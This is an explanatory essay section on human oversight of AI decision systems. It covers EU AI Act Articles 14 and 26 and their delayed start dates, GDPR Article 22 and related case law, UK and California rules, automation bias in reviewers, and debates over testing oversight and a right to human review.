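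An organisation can also reserve some routine work for people. Suppose the organisation with 10,000 cases a day has 20 trainees, and each decides 50 ordinary cases a day without AI, at three minutes a case. Together they would decide 1,000 cases a day, which would take 50 hours, more than half the time that ten supervisors spend on escalations. Nobody has yet shown how much practice of this kind is enough to produce a good supervisor. The practice partly makes up for the time it takes, because once a senior colleague has checked the trainees' answers, the organisation can compare them with the model's and measure the model's error rate on cases that nobody would have escalated.

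## What the law requires of reviewers

An organisation is not entirely free to decide how much practice, time and authority its reviewers get. The EU's AI Act requires the companies that build and use certain AI systems to make human oversight possible. Data protection laws apply more narrowly, giving people extra rights when nobody really took part in a decision that affects them. Both kinds of law place duties on organisations, not on individual reviewers.

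### What providers must make possible

The AI Act's oversight rules cover only "high-risk" systems, such as tools that sift job applications or AI safety components in certain regulated products. The invoice model would probably not be high-risk. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes draft European Commission guidelines under which human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", so a company cannot avoid these rules by adding a reviewer.

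The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the main oversight rule. Providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The rule lists five things the overseer must be able to do. The examples here involve a recruiter whose software recommends which applicants to reject.

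| What the overseer must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance | Know that the tool learned mostly from domestic CVs, and notice odd scores for foreign degrees |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Remember that a low score makes a good CV look worse |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a score of 70 is a rank or a probability |
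| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Invite an applicant whom the tool rejected |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts safely | Pause automatic rejection emails |

The first item comes closest to a rule about out-of-range cases, because understanding a system's limits requires some idea of what it was trained on. The second is weaker than it looks because it requires only awareness, and planted errors still misled the physicians who had taken a course on AI. A provider might satisfy the wording with a warning in the manual, even if the warning changes nobody's behaviour.

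All five items apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks faces out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. If each reviewer confirms 20% of false matches and 90% of true ones, and they judge independently, requiring both to agree protects more people from mistaken identification by cutting confirmed false matches to 4%, but it also misses more true matches, since only 81% are confirmed.

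EU or national law can waive the two-reviewer rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. A false match in these areas can deprive someone of their liberty, so the exception removes much of the protection where people may need it most.

### What deployers must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This covers several of the conditions reviewers need to act on a doubt. It does not mention time, though a regulator could reasonably treat time as part of "support". The article also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and sets no maximum caseload.

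Deployers who control the input data must also ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. An employer that feeds foreign CVs into a tool intended for domestic ones could breach this duty even if its recruiters are careful.

Deployers also have duties that resemble the systemic layer of oversight. They must monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use. Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them.

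### When the duties start

None of these duties applied in December 2026. They were due to start for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| **2 December 2027** | Rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring and biometric identification |
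| **2 August 2028** | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products covered by Annex I |
| **2 August 2030** | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

The Act's high-risk rules may never apply to older systems in private use. If a provider releases a CV-screening tool before 2 December 2027, the rules will apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. A company could therefore use an old tool for years without any duty under the Act to assign a competent overseer.

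Organisations must already take measures to support the development of AI literacy among their staff, and this duty covers ordinary systems such as the invoice model. Until July 2026, the Act went further and required them to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy.

### The missing guidance

The European Commission must publish guidelines on how to apply Articles 14 and 26, but none seem to have appeared by early December 2026. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only which systems are high-risk. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a *Human oversight guideline* (2025) that offers practical recommendations until European standards are ready.

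A provider that follows one of these standards, once it is officially published, is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that only the standard on quality management has appeared.

The oversight standard is still a draft and was open for public comment until 7 October 2026. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the edition from the German standards body DIN, has clauses on overloaded overseers, testing for automation bias, keeping biometric reviewers independent of each other, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible.

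The final version may arrive quickly because CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European bodies that write the standards, adopted an exceptional procedure that lets AI standards skip the final vote if the consultation goes well. They then leave the comments they received for the next version. If they use this procedure for the oversight standard, a weak clause on automation bias could become the official benchmark before anyone corrects it.

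### When human involvement counts as real

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. A company can make such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a company has a reason to put a person at the end of the process.

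Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, human review must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

Courts have also looked beyond formal arrangements to how decisions are made in practice. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers whom its software suspected of fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found their part to be little more than symbolic. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that had supplied a score to a bank, which then decided whether to lend. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it, so Article 22 could apply even when a bank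 employee made the final decision.

Two newer laws define human involvement more explicitly. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and requires organisations to consider how far profiling produced the decision. California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making set out what a reviewer must know, do and have the power to change.

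| Law | When a person's part counts | What follows if it does not | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GDPR, Article 22** | The reviewer can change the decision, is competent to do so and considers the relevant data | The decision is unlawful unless an exception applies | In force |
| **UK Act of 2025** | The involvement is meaningful | The decision is usually lawful, but the person can demand human intervention and contest it | In force since February 2026 |
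| **California's regulations** | The reviewer can interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision | The business must give notice and, with exceptions, let people opt out or appeal to a person | Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027 |

### Two hundred approvals an hour

Suppose a recruiter reviewing the software's recommendations to reject applicants approves 200 an hour. That leaves 18 seconds for each, enough to read 72 words at 240 words a minute, or about an eighth of a 600-word CV.

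None of these laws sets a minimum time. Eighteen seconds may be enough if the recruiter only has to check whether a lorry driver holds the right licence, but it is not enough to judge someone's whole career. Here we assume that the job requires such a judgment and that the recruiter has full authority to overrule the software.

Under the GDPR, the recruiter's review would probably not count as meaningful human involvement, because nobody can consider all the relevant data in 18 seconds. Even if the recruiter took somewhat longer, the decision might still count as automated, since the reasoning in the SCHUFA case could apply if the score largely determines the outcome. A British employer would probably fail the UK test too, but with milder consequences. It could keep using the software if it told applicants about the decisions and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest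 the result.

In California, the recruiter might pass two parts of the test by understanding the score and having the authority to reject it. The review fails the third part, which requires analysing the output together with other relevant information.

Under the AI Act, by contrast, the employer's duties will be the same whether or not the recruiter actually reviews the recommendations. Approving 200 recommendations an hour would not automatically breach Article 26, but it would be strong evidence that the recruiter lacked the necessary support, particularly if the employer had set the pace. The records could add to this evidence. If 5% of the recommendations are wrong and the recruiter approves all 1,600 in an eight-hour day, about 80 people lose their chance of a job because of uncorrected errors.

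If the employer cut the pace to 30 CVs an hour, a competent recruiter would have two minutes for each and would probably pass all these tests. But the pathologists followed some wrong advice even without a countdown, and the Greek teachers left marks too low even with the right answers in front of them. The legal tests are useful for exposing a review that exists only on paper, but much less useful for telling whether a sincere review catches errors.

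### Green's case against oversight mandates

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) bases a broader criticism on this gap. It surveys 41 policies and finds two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them. Second, the policies legitimise flawed and controversial algorithms. A government can defend an otherwise indefensible risk score by saying that a human makes the final decision. The promise of oversight then makes the public feel safer without improving the algorithm, and front-line staff take the blame when it fails.

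Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all for the decision in question and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and reject the plan.

The experiments on professionals give strong evidence of the first flaw. But Green's conclusion is too broad if it means that oversight never works, because staff at the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County were less likely to follow wrong scores than right ones. The second flaw, that oversight rules legitimise bad systems, is harder to establish. It would require knowing how many agencies would have abandoned an algorithm if they could not have pointed to a human reviewer, which a survey of policies cannot show.

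The AI Act addresses part of the criticism. Oversight is only one of its requirements for high-risk systems, alongside rules on data quality and accuracy, and Gaube and colleagues describe it as a way to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards. The Commission also refused to exempt systems with a human reviewer, which removes one incentive for token oversight. Green's argument applies more strongly to Article 22 of the GDPR, because a reviewer's involvement can take a decision outside that rule.

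### A duty to test oversight

While the AI Act was still a proposal, a researcher objected in The Parliament Magazine that it took effective oversight for granted. The article cites the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving car killed in the United States in 2018. The car had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes when it alerted its operator, 0.2 seconds before the collision. The operator was present, as an oversight rule would require, but had no realistic chance to act. The researcher also reported an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor algorithmic advice, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

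The article made three proposals. The Act should acknowledge that oversight sometimes cannot work. The assessment that a high-risk system must pass before sale should include randomised trials of whether people use the system's good advice and reject its bad advice. And nobody should deploy a system in its current form if oversight cannot prevent its biases.

Lawmakers did not adopt the trials. Article 14 still requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system, but it doesn't say how to measure effectiveness. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), traditional compliance tests cannot easily check such a requirement. An inspector can see whether a stop button exists, but needs an experiment to learn whether anyone will press it in time. The draft standard's clause on testing for automation bias may come closest to the proposal,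 though following a standard is voluntary.

The main difficulty with a compulsory trial is who would run it. Providers of most Annex III systems assess their own compliance, so they would also test their own oversight, before sale and with reviewers and a workload they chose. A trial in which rested recruiters check 30 CVs an hour reveals little about oversight at an employer that demands 200, or at one whose applicants come from another country. The deployer would have to repeat the test with its own staff and cases, and again after a major update, which would be expensive for a small firm.

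A reasonable compromise would be to require a full trial from the provider and a smaller check from each deployer, with the stress tests and planted errors that some organisations could already use. The cost is easier to justify for a system that can deny someone a job or a benefit than for one that sorts invoices. If the trial shows that reviewers do not catch the errors, the regulator should require the provider to improve the system or withdraw it, because a longer warning about automation bias is unlikely to help.

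### Human review as a right

People may be entitled to have someone reconsider a decision about them even if routine oversight adds little accuracy. When the GDPR permits an automated decision under a contract or with consent, the person can obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the result.

This review differs from routine checking because the affected person starts it and can bring new evidence. An applicant can explain that the tool misread a foreign degree, an error that neither the software nor a hurried recruiter would have detected.

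Appeals may also help reviewers find wrongful rejections. Suppose the tool rejects 10,000 applicants, 500 of them wrongly, and that 30% of those wrongly rejected appeal, compared with 3% of the rest. That makes 150 + 285 = 435 appeals. About 34% of them are justified, whereas only 5% of all rejections are wrong. Reviewing the appeals at six minutes each takes about 44 hours, slightly less than the 50 hours needed to check all 10,000 rejections at 200 an hour.

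But in this example, 350 wrongly rejected applicants never appeal, some because they do not know that software was involved and others because they lack the confidence or time to object. A right to review therefore cannot replace the employer's own search for errors.

Another argument for the right does not depend on accuracy. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that, in a democracy, those who judge others should themselves be open to judgment. A judge can one day stand trial and a recruiter can apply for a job, but software is never subject to the kind of decision it produces.

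In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, another legal scholar, is sceptical of such a right and suggests that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might serve people better. Human decisions can also be biased and hard to explain, and a wrongly rejected applicant may care more about getting the job than about who reads the appeal.

The disagreement is about what people lose when nobody hears them. If they lose only a correct decision, Huq's alternative is better wherever the machine is more accurate. If people also have an interest in putting their case to someone who can answer for the result, a better model does not satisfy that interest. The second view is more persuasive for decisions such as dismissal or the loss of a benefit, where someone exercises power over another person and should have to give reasons. It is much less persuasive for a disputed invoice. In either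 case, the person hearing the appeal needs the time and authority to change the outcome, so an applicant gains very little by appealing to the recruiter with 18 seconds per case.
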